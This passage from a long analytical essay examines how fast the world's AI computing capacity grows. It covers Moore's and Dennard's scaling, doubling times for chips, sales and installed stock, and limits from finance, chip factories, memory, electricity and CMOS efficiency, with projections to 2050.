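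The answer is less certain for more demanding questions. A data centre that uses 300 megawatts sustains about 3×10^20 FLOP/s at Sharma's efficiency, which is 300,000 brain-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain but less than a third of one at 10^21. The reference stock would have to grow 410-fold to supply one brain-equivalent, at 10^15, for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. Anyone who expects AI to soon do most of the world's work has to argue either that it needs much less computing than that per person, as the token counts suggest for some tasks, or that the stock will grow very fast.

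The ratio can also serve as a minimum if the forecaster makes an assumption about software. If Carlsmith is right that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and if developers find programs as efficient as he thinks possible, the chips of the reference case could run at least 20 million systems with human abilities when fully used. The first such programs may be much less efficient, so fewer could run at first. Forecasters can measure the operations directly for tasks that AI already does, and they need the brain only for the other tasks, where it is the only working example.

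## Which quantity doubles, and how fast

The reference stock would have to double 8.7 times to supply one brain-equivalent for every living person. That takes 17 years if it doubles every two years, and six and a half if it doubles every nine months. Both intervals come from measurements, but of different quantities. The two-year interval comes from Moore's law, which describes the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do a computer's work) on a single chip. The nine-month interval is Epoch AI's figure for the AI computing capacity that companies sell each quarter. Neither is exactly the rate at which the installed stock grows, which is what T stands for in the formula.

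### What Moore counted

Gordon Moore, then research director of the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip. Components on the same piece of silicon share its cost and packaging, so adding more makes each one cheaper. But more complicated chips are more likely to be faulty, and beyond a certain number the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore found that this number had roughly doubled every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

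Moore had little evidence for the trend. He drew a line through five points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) reports that he later recalled having "blindly extrapolated" the trend.

Moore expected the number of components to double every twelve months and the cost of a component to fall to a tenth within five years, which means halving every eighteen months. His paper gives no doubling time for the speed of computers or for the world's total computing power.

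Ten years later the forecast had held up well. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, divided the growth since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area. Components were packed 32 times more densely because lines were finer. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "device and circuit cleverness", such as wasting less space between components. The three factors multiply to 64,000. Each took more than a year to double, with area taking 3.7 years, density from finer lines 3.2 years and cleverness 2.4 years.

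Moore thought that cleverness could at most quadruple the number of components again, because the newest memory chips had little wasted space left. The other two factors alone would double the number every 1.7 years. He predicted a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, the version most people now quote. The popular eighteen-month version comes from his Intel colleague David House, who was estimating chip performance and allowed for transistors becoming faster as well as more numerous.

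Moore's 1975 revision is a good model for projecting the world's computing power. He predicted the slowdown before it showed in the curve, because he had separated the causes of growth and asked how long each could last.

### Dennard scaling

For about thirty years it hardly mattered which quantity people meant by Moore's law, because smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM gave the rules for this in 1974. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly

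P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Suppose engineers make every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance also falls by 1.4, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power therefore changes by a factor of

(1/1.4) × (1/1.4²) × 1.4 = 1/1.4²

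or about half. Twice as many transistors now fit on the same area, so the chip produces no more heat than before, although it has twice the transistors and each runs 40% faster. Moore had noticed part of this in 1965, writing that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit area. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) explains why the rules mattered so much: without them, adding transistors would eventually have melted the chip.

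Under these rules, each time transistor density doubles, a chip does 2.8 times as much switching on the same power. If density doubles every two years, switching per joule doubles every 16 months. This is close to the 19 months (1.57 years) of Koomey's law, which Sandberg used in his reply to Krauss.

Dennard scaling ended because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leak grows about tenfold each time designers lower the voltage at which it switches on by a tenth of a volt. The chip company Rambus says the industry generally agrees that Dennard's scaling rules broke down between 2005 and 2007. It quotes Intel's Mark Bohr, who wrote that following the rules was no longer enough.

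If the voltage stays fixed, only the capacitance falls, and the energy per switch drops by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.8 each time density doubles. Work per joule would then double every four years. In a 2019 analysis of graphics chips, which Epoch AI cites, FLOP/s per watt doubled every three to four years, so designers have done slightly better than in this simple calculation.

Clock speeds also stopped rising. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz desktop processor in 2004, and the H100 runs at less than 2 gigahertz. Designers used the extra transistors to build more circuits that work in parallel, although some parts of a chip may have to stay off to limit heat. Neural networks suit such chips because most of their multiplications don't depend on one another. Programs in which each step depends on the previous one have gained much less.

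### Doubling times for chips and totals

Since the mid-2000s, the quantities that people confuse have grown at very different rates. The table gives a recent doubling time for each. The energy figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, or grew by a factor of 2.52 a year, while their power needs doubled every year. Performance per watt therefore grew by a factor of about 1.26 a year (2.52/2).

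| Quantity | Yearly growth factor | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1.3 | 2.4 years | 2016–2025 | Nvidia's specifications |
| FLOP/s per chip | 1.8 | 1.2 years | 2016–2025 | Epoch AI |
| FLOP/s per dollar | 1.5 | 1.7 years | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |
| FLOP per joule | 1.3 | 3 years | 2019–2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 1.3 | 2.6 years | 2016–2025 | Nvidia's specifications |
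| Memory bandwidth of all AI chips | 4.1 | 6 months | Since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| New AI capacity per quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | Since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Installed AI capacity | 3 | 7.6 months | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5 | 5 months | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |

The three rows that run from 2016 to 2025 compare Nvidia's P100 with its GB300. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors and the GB300 has 208 billion, 14 times as many. Moore's two-year doubling time therefore still roughly holds, but only if the GB300 counts as one chip. It consists of two large pieces of silicon joined together, and the number of transistors per piece has taken more than three years to double.

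Epoch AI puts the GB300's performance at roughly 200 times the P100's. Extra transistors explain a factor of 14. Most of the rest comes from shorter numbers and from circuits that the P100 lacked, which are built for the multiplications in neural networks. Epoch AI's measure multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits, so a chip normally gains nothing from using shorter numbers. The GB300 does gain, because it is unusually fast in 4-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic the improvement is about 130-fold, which makes the doubling time 1.3 years instead of 1.2.

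Over the same nine years, the speed at which the chip reads its memory rose only elevenfold, so running a language model for a single user has sped up far less than FLOP/s per chip has grown. The total memory bandwidth of all AI chips grew far faster because companies bought many more chips. However, that running total starts from zero in 2022, so its early growth was bound to be fast.

Performance per dollar has improved unevenly. It rose only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced earlier chips. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years. The average also mixes two kinds of price, because Google and Amazon get their own chips at procurement cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay its profit margin.

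Energy efficiency also improves unevenly. Based on totals from Epoch AI's sales table, chips sold in the third quarter of 2024 drew up to about 810 watts per H100-equivalent, and those sold a year later drew up to about 540. Efficiency therefore improved by 49% in one year, twice the long-run rate.

Training compute grows faster than anything else in the table. For years, developers have increased it by using more chips, better chips and longer runs. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, so the figure of five times a year may be out of date.

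Growth at the largest single site can also be mistaken for growth in the world's total computing power. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That can happen without any change in the world's total if companies put more of their chips in one place.

### More chips and better chips

New capacity in any period is the number of chips sold multiplied by the average performance of each. Their growth factors multiply, which means that the reciprocals of the doubling times add up:

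1/T(new capacity) = 1/T(number of chips) + 1/T(performance per chip)

If performance per chip doubles every two years, a loose reading of Moore's law, and the number of chips sold grows by 80% a year, then the capacity added each year grows by a factor of 1.41 × 1.8, or about 2.55, and doubles about every nine months. The table starts with sales of one million H100s and assumes that sales had already grown at this rate for years.

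| Year | Chips sold, millions | H100-equivalents per chip | New capacity, millions of H100-equivalents | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 16.5 | 27.2 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 4.0 | 42.0 | 69.2 |

After four years, each new chip is four times as fast, but total computing power is 42 times as large. A forecaster who applied the chips' two-year doubling time to the total would underestimate it by a factor of about ten.

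The share of growth in computing power that comes from more chips, rather than better ones, varies a lot. For leading AI supercomputers, it was about half. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter summary of the survey, reports that the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.6 a year and that performance per chip grew at about the same rate.

Sales of all AI chips look quite different. By Epoch AI's table, the five companies sold about 2.25 million chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.7 million a year later, an increase of only 20%. The capacity of those chips rose 2.9-fold, from 1.36 million to 3.89 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip was 2.4 times as powerful. Part of that gain came from a shift away from slow models. In 2024, 39% of the chips sold had a fifth of an H100's capacity or less, such as Google's TPU v5e and Nvidia's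 H20. A year later such chips had almost disappeared from the table, so this part of the gain can't be repeated.

A year later, growth again came more from the number of chips than from better chips, at least for Google's chips. According to Epoch AI, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing capacity doubled, so the average chip's capacity rose by about a fifth.

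Growth can also be split into higher spending and more performance per dollar. Epoch AI's price data imply spending of about $120 billion on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars, a rise of 63%. The chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Together, these increases would multiply new capacity by 3.1, but Epoch AI's own figure for 2025 is 2.7. The two figures differ because the 91% gain rates the GB300 by its 4-bit speed, while Epoch AI uses its 8-bit speed when counting H100-equivalents. Using the 8-bit speed cuts the gain per dollar to 67%, and 1.63 × 1.67 is 2.7. On that basis, higher spending and more performance per dollar contributed about equally.

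### Chips that fail or retire

The installed stock also loses chips. In an earlier study of Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI assumed that they last five years on average, a compromise between two very different failure rates. A supercomputer with 18,688 graphics chips averaged one failure per chip every 2.9 years. Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 268 chip failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one per chip every nine years. Not every failure destroys a chip, so real lifetimes may be longer.

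Epoch AI repeated the calculation with lifetimes of three and nine years. The total was 3×10^21 FLOP/s with the shorter lifetime and 4×10^21 with the longer one, but it grew by a factor of 2.3 a year in both cases. If sales grow steadily, a fixed lifetime removes about the same fraction of the stock each year, which lowers the total without changing its growth rate.

Retirements matter little only while growth is this fast. If sales grew by 25% a year, chips more than five years old would make up a third of everything ever sold, and much of each year's production would replace old chips.

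### Additions and stock

New capacity and the total stock can have different doubling times. The stock grows each year by that year's additions minus retirements, so its growth rate depends on how large the additions are relative to the existing stock. If companies sold the same amount every year, additions would never double, but the stock would still grow.

In 2025 the stock tripled, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. Working backwards from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 gives additions of about 13.3 million in 2025 and 4.9 million in 2024, which leaves a stock of 1.7 million at the end of 2023. The stock therefore grew nearly fourfold in 2024. It was growing faster than additions because the surge in sales had started from such a small base.

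If additions grew 2.5-fold every year from then on, the stock would grow 2.7-fold in the first year and 2.6-fold in the second, getting steadily closer to 2.5. The stock and additions grow at the same rate only after additions have grown at a constant rate for some time. If additions stayed at 13.3 million a year instead, the stock would still double in a year and a half, then take three years to double again.

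The growth of additions is usually a better starting point for projections than the growth of the stock, because it shows a change in trend sooner. Projecting forward the stock's tripling in 2025 would extend a sales boom that had already slowed. Over five years, tripling every year gives a factor of 243, while growth of 2.5 times a year gives 98.

Even with good data, it is easy to confuse growth in total capacity with growth in sales. Epoch AI reports that total available capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, but it fitted that trend to the amount sold each quarter. The two rates may have been close over that period, though they need not have been.

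### Why published growth rates disagree

Published growth rates for computing capacity run from zero to sixfold a year:

| Source | What grew | Period | Yearly growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert and López | General-purpose computers | 1986–2007 | 1.61 | 17 months |
| Hilbert and López | Application-specific devices | 1986–2007 | 1.86 | 13 months |
| AI Impacts | All computing hardware | 2007–2015 | 1 to 1.25 | 3.1 years or more |
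| Epoch AI | Installed Nvidia data-centre chips | 2019–2024 | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold per quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold per quarter | 2023 | About 6 | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months |

Growth rates differ between periods even within a single inventory. Hilbert and López's combined total grew by 63% a year from 1986 to 1993, 87% from 1993 to 2000 and 95% from 2000 to 2007. Growth sped up because application-specific devices, the faster-growing group, made up an increasing share of the total. Extrapolating the doubling time from the first seven years would have underestimated growth over the next fourteen.

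The slow growth after 2007 is harder to explain. AI Impacts had rejected Naik's much higher total as unaffordable, but this implied that growth had suddenly fallen from over 80% a year to 25% or less. A mistake in the 2007 inventory could explain the drop, so Grace (2016), writing for AI Impacts, also checked the cost of that hardware. She estimated about $1 trillion, a plausible 1.5% of world output, and left the slowdown unexplained.

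Some of the slowdown may be real, since Dennard scaling ended at about the same time. But the estimate compares two totals obtained in different ways, and an error in either one changes the growth rate a great deal. If the 2007 inventory were four times too high, the upper limit would be 46% a year. The 0 to 25% figure is weak evidence that computing can stagnate for years, and averaging it with the others would be a mistake.

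Epoch AI's figures rest on much better data. For Nvidia's installed chips, it took the hardware in known data centres and scaled it up to match Nvidia's revenue, because the known sites accounted for only about a fifth of spending. It varied its assumptions about how fast chip prices fall, how long delivery takes and how many large sites were missing from its data. The growth rate stayed between 2.3 and 2.4 times a year, except when Epoch AI used yearly instead of quarterly totals, which lowered it to 2.1. Measurement error is therefore unlikely to explain the large gap between this rate and 3.3. The Nvidia study starts three years earlier, ends before Blackwell chips appeared in its data, and leaves out Google and Amazon.

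The choice of starting year matters mainly because spending jumped in 2023. Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after, according to Epoch AI. Between the first and last quarters of 2023, spending on AI chips rose about fourfold, while performance per dollar hardly changed. Capacity grew that year because buyers spent more, and better chips contributed mainly later on.

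One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5 averages 3.3 times a year, which happens to match Epoch AI's trend since 2022. An average can fit a whole period without matching the growth in any single year. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that trend, 2.7 to 4.1, excludes the 2.5 that it measured from 2024 onwards. The interval reflects only how precisely a straight line fits the past quarters, so it doesn't account for a change in the trend.

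Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect only a pause between generations of chips. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips by October 2026, but its latest accounts, for the quarter ending in July, didn't include any sales of them.

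## What continued doubling requires

Each doubling of computing power requires money to pay for the chips, factories to make them and power stations to run them. A forecaster who holds the doubling time T constant assumes that all of these can keep up. The growth in new capacity must come from higher spending, better performance per dollar, or both.

Performance per dollar has historically risen by about 30% a year, according to Epoch AI, and it rose by about 50% a year from 2023 to 2025. For new capacity to double every nine months, or grow 2.5-fold a year, spending must therefore rise by 67% to 92% a year. With flat spending, new capacity would still double every 1.7 to 2.6 years, so a two-year doubling can continue for as long as chips keep improving at these rates. A nine-month doubling takes a larger share of the world's income every year.

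### Money

Spending is growing about as fast as the nine-month doubling requires. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown by about 70% a year since the second quarter of 2023. Their cash from operations had grown by 23% a year, and if both trends continued, spending would exceed it around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already exceeded its cash from operations, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028.

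The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operations brought in 30% more cash.

Companies without spare cash can still raise money. FactSet (2026) describes all five companies as turning to debt, new shares and large leases. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity, Amazon sold bonds, and all five were still profitable.

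The best evidence that lenders will finance continued doubling is Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic. The company announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, and investors have since committed nearly that much in debt. About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, and $15.2 billion for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the TPU debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected debt.

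Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for the next year or two. But most of the money depends on guarantees from suppliers, who would be in trouble at the same time as their customers if demand for AI disappointed. The sums also grow quickly. The Anthropic deals come to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the upper estimate of $50 billion from Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Information cites a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of data-centre demand by 2030, estimates the required investment at nearly $7 trillion, and considers capital a tighter constraint than chips.

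Continued doubling becomes much harder to sustain after 2030. Total AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it kept growing by 70% a year, it would reach 10% of today's world output in a little over four years and all of it in about nine.

Epoch AI makes a related argument about the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If their capacity quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. Continuing to quadruple would then require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI begins to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

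That could happen. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculates that a chip able to run a human-level software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, about fifteen times what an H100 cost to rent in 2026. If chips became that valuable, it would make sense to spend far more than 1% of world output on them. But a forecaster who extends the nine-month doubling beyond the early 2030s is predicting an economic transformation, and should defend that prediction instead of presenting the result as a continuation of the trend.

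### Chip factories and memory

In early 2026, chips were a tighter constraint than power. C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips, said on an earnings call that cloud companies had planned their power supply years ahead and had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" (quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*).

The main AI chip families are all moving to TSMC's N3 manufacturing process, which until 2026 mostly served phones and PCs. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 N3 wafers (silicon discs that are cut into chips) a month by the second quarter of 2026. This still didn't meet demand, and *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (TechNode, 2026) reports that the company was planning to raise prices by up to 15%.

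Dwarkesh divides the recent threefold yearly growth in computing capacity into three causes:

1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8 = 3.0

The factor of 1.4 comes from Moore's law, the 1.2 from new factories, and the 1.8 from AI's growing share of the most advanced wafers. That share can't exceed 100%. Without growth in that share, capacity would grow 1.68-fold a year (1.4 × 1.2) and double every 16 months. The 8.7 doublings that separate the reference stock from one brain-equivalent per person would take 11.6 years instead of six and a half.

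The slowdown may already be under way. A rise in AI's share of N3 wafers from 60% to 86% is a factor of 1.43, not 1.8, and would slow growth in 2027 to 2.4 times. But TSMC's next process, N2, is starting out with phone chips, as N3 did, and AI companies may be able to displace them there too.

TSMC was slow to respond. Its capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, well over two years into the boom. In January 2026 it announced it would spend up to $56 billion that year, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. That is about a thirteenth of what Wall Street expected companies to spend on AI infrastructure. TSMC must build cleanrooms before it can install more machines, and Chiam and colleagues expect it to fall short of demand for two years.

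The most complex of those machines print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed the supply chain with Dwarkesh in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. According to 2ooks' notes on the interview, *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, ASML makes about 70 of these machines a year and will make about 100 a year by 2030, which is growth of less than 10% a year.

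Some wafers meant for phones could be used for AI chips instead. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for phones in 2026 could make about 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, those chips would add about a sixth to the reference stock.

They would also need memory, which is scarce too. AI chips use stacks of fast memory that take about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and the next generation will take nearly four times as much. If sales of consumer devices fell by a quarter, the wafers no longer needed for their memory could supply roughly a quarter of the fast memory that AI chips require in 2026. Those wafers would have produced enough ordinary memory to equal nearly 80% of that requirement, but they would yield only about a third as many bits of fast memory. Memory makers also have less reason to switch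 to fast memory, because shortages have made ordinary memory about as profitable.

Packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, was the main bottleneck earlier in the boom. This bottleneck has since eased, partly because TSMC can send the work to other companies. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) argues that demand is more likely than supply to limit the number of AI systems with mind-like traits up to 2050, because industry has met the demand for processors for half a century.

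Dwarkesh also takes the history seriously. He recalls that the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet in 1980 that a basket of metals would become scarcer and more expensive, and lost. But Dwarkesh thinks chipmakers can't raise output or find substitutes as easily as mines can. That is probably correct over a few years, and the doubling time should lengthen. Still, a quarter of a century is long enough to build many factories, so a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence about computing power in 2050.

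### Demand

Customers also have to want all this capacity. In 2026 they did, as token use was growing about tenfold a year, much faster than capacity. Google alone was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and Epoch AI cites a count of about 5 billion for all providers. Anthropic cut its users' quotas at peak hours, and according to Dwarkesh, the price of renting chips at short notice rose by over 40% from its February low.

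Epoch AI warns that token counts are a poor measure of demand for computing, because they combine small models with large ones and because falling prices may explain some of the growth. Tenfold annual growth also cannot last long if people are to read the output. Five billion tokens a second is 0.6 for every living person, and a person thinks at the equivalent of about 8 tokens a second. Output per person would reach that rate after a little more than one more year of tenfold growth. Most of the growth after that would have to come from agents working on their own, and companies will pay for those only if the work is worth more than the computing costs.

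Governments could also slow the growth deliberately. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined legislation to do this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would let governments block risky training and make developers wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Such rules would restrict the use of chips more directly than their production.

### Electricity

Power seems unlikely to stop the growth before 2030. On current trends, AI data centres in the United States could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, compared with an average of 120 for all of American industry in 2025. But the owner of an H100 can afford to outbid most other users of electricity, because running the chip at full power for five years costs about $3,000 at American industrial prices, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023. Ostrovsky (2026) points out in *What you need to know about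 AI energy use* that the AI company xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. The existing American grid could also supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times, though Ostrovsky adds that they would already do this if it were easy.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an earlier study of such constraints, estimated that training runs of 2×10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. One such run, spread over 100 days, would need 2.3×10^22 FLOP/s, slightly more than the peak speed of the whole reference stock. The forecast is bold, but it covers only a few years.

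Over a longer period, the power required depends on whether capacity grows faster than efficiency:

P(t) = P0 × 2^((t − t0)/T) / g^(t − t0)

P0 is the power that the chips draw at the start, and g is the yearly growth factor of operations per joule. In January 2026 The Decoder reported Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips alone needed over 10 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, a whole facility, with cooling, networking and other equipment, takes about 2.5 times as much power as its chips. That brings the total to about 25 gigawatts, not far below New York State's peak demand of 31. Epoch AI puts the improvement in leading chips at roughly 40% a year, which makes g about 1.4.

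There are 23.5 years between mid-2026 and the start of 2050. Over that time, an improvement of 40% a year makes chips about 2,700 times as efficient. If capacity doubles every seven months, there is time for 40.3 doublings, a factor of 1.3×10^12, and the power needed is

10^10 × 1.3×10^12 / 2,700 ≈ 5×10^18 watts

or about 30 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth (1.7×10^17 watts). A nine-month doubling gives 31.3 doublings and requires about 10^16 watts, 500 times the world's present energy use of 2×10^13 watts. With a two-year doubling, capacity grows about 3,400-fold, only slightly more than efficiency, and the chips need 13 gigawatts.

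Long before 2050, the faster trends would require as much energy as the whole world uses today. With a nine-month doubling, power use grows by 80% a year and reaches that level in 2039. With a seven-month doubling, it reaches that level in 2035.

The figure of 40% a year for efficiency growth is uncertain. Epoch AI describes the same trend as a doubling every 2.7 years, but that is only 29% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives 34% a year for leading systems. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months and its power every ten months, which implies that efficiency improved by 43% a year. At 29% a year, all the power figures for 2050 would be 6.5 times as high. The two-year doubling would then need 83 gigawatts, which is still feasible, and the other two would be even further from feasible.

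### How efficient chips can become

So the two-year doubling looks sustainable as far as energy is concerned, provided that efficiency keeps improving for another 23 years. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far it can go with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. They found that two costs matter, switching transistors and charging the wires between them. The minimum energy for one operation is

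E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

where Q is the energy to switch one transistor, N is the number of transistors switched (and of wires charged), C is the capacitance of a wire per metre, L is the average length of a wire and V is the voltage.

Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but the wires don't improve in the same way. Their capacitance per metre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Sending a single bit across a modern chip takes about 600 femtojoules (10^-15 joules), four times as much as a whole 16-bit operation. Lowering the voltage would help most, because the energy depends on the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and Ho and colleagues considered voltages down to 0.1. Below that, a transistor's "on" and "off" states become too similar for complex circuits to work reliably.

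For each quantity they chose a plausible range, such as 30 to 3,000 transistors per operation, and repeatedly drew random values from it. The central estimate of the limit was 4.7×10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that the energy for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the limit for 16-bit arithmetic is 2.9×10^14 operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4×10^12, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

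The reference stock performs 2×10^22 FLOP/s on 10 gigawatts, or 2×10^12 operations per joule, which is 145 times below the estimated limit. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips will reach that limit in 2041. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the range within one standard deviation is 2036 to 2046. Even the later date is before 2050, and the electricity calculation assumed a 2,700-fold improvement, which is more than the estimated limit allows.

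| Doubling time | Growth in capacity by 2050 | Chip power in 2050 if efficiency always improves 40% a year | Chip power in 2050 if efficiency stops at the CMOS limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3×10^12 | 5×10^18 W | 9×10^19 W |
| 9 months | 2.7×10^9 | 10^16 W | 2×10^17 W |
| 16 months | 200,000 | 7×10^11 W | 1.4×10^13 W |
| 2 years | 3,400 | 1.3×10^10 W | 2.4×10^11 W |

At the CMOS limit, the two-year doubling requires 240 gigawatts for the chips and about 600 gigawatts for whole facilities, or 3% of the world's present energy use, which is large but conceivable. The 16-month doubling, the rate left in Dwarkesh's estimate once AI has taken over the advanced wafers, would require most of the world's present energy supply for the chips alone.

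Recent chips suggest that efficiency gains may already be slowing. Sharma notes that Nvidia's Rubin is not clearly more efficient per chip than Blackwell, because it draws about twice as much power. In 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity, Nvidia rates the Blackwell B200 at about 18×10^15 FLOP/s and Rubin at 50×10^15, so operations per joule rose by between 20% and 55% in two years, whereas the trend would have given 96%. Rubin gains more in practice because it reads its memory nearly three times as fast. Using shorter numbers helped in the past, but AI chips have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

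Landauer's bound is much further away, at about 5×10^17 FLOP per joule for today's multiplier circuits, based on Carlsmith's figures. That is 250,000 times the efficiency of the reference stock, and efficiency growing 40% a year would not reach it until 2063. Physics therefore doesn't rule out a 2,700-fold improvement by 2050, but engineers would probably have to replace CMOS to achieve it.

### Replacing an exhausted technology

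Ray Kurzweil, among others, has argued that when one computing technology reaches its limits, another replaces it and the overall trend continues. Operations per joule doubled about every year and a half from 1946 to 2000, while transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. A forecast made in 1946 from the limits of vacuum tubes would have greatly underestimated the computers of 2000.

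Forecasts of limits have failed more recently too. In the early 2000s the chip industry predicted in its roadmap that leakage from switched-off transistors would soon account for most of a processor's power. Manufacturers then cut leakage by orders of magnitude by adopting FinFETs, transistors whose gate surrounds a raised channel on three sides. One study found in 2014 that leakage accounted for less than 2% of the energy processors used. A 2005 estimate cited by Ho and colleagues put the maximum for the technology of the time at about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. In 2024 the American supercomputer El Capitan achieved 59 billion.

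Ho and colleagues deliberately left possible successors to CMOS out of their calculation. Reversible circuits recover most of the energy used in switching instead of releasing it as heat, and could in principle go below Landauer's bound. Optical links would avoid charging long wires. Computing inside the memory would reduce the need to move data.

The history is a good reason not to treat the CMOS limit as final, but a weaker reason to expect uninterrupted growth of 40% a year, because new technologies haven't kept the pace constant. Since 2000, efficiency has doubled only about every 2.7 years, despite FinFETs and specialised AI chips. FinFETs were also a modification that existing factories could adopt, whereas reversible or optical computers would need new designs from the ground up. If computing power doubled every two years, a successor that arrived a decade late would mean a larger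 electricity bill. Even a very good successor wouldn't be enough for a nine-month doubling, because chips that reached Landauer's bound by 2050 with today's multiplier circuits would still need about 10^14 watts, five times the world's present energy use.

AI might bring chips to the CMOS limit sooner by designing better layouts, but this would not raise the limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses roughly ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need, and their limit already allows for designs with little of this overhead. To get past that limit, AI would have to help invent a successor to CMOS, which is harder, and manufacturers would then have to build factories for it.

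Dwarkesh expects that robots will eventually build computers from sand and copper at little more than the cost of the materials. This could remove the shortages of both money and factories, but the chips would still produce heat. If computing power doubled every nine months until 2050, chips at the CMOS limit would give off about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun.

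## Projections to 2050 and the record of earlier ones

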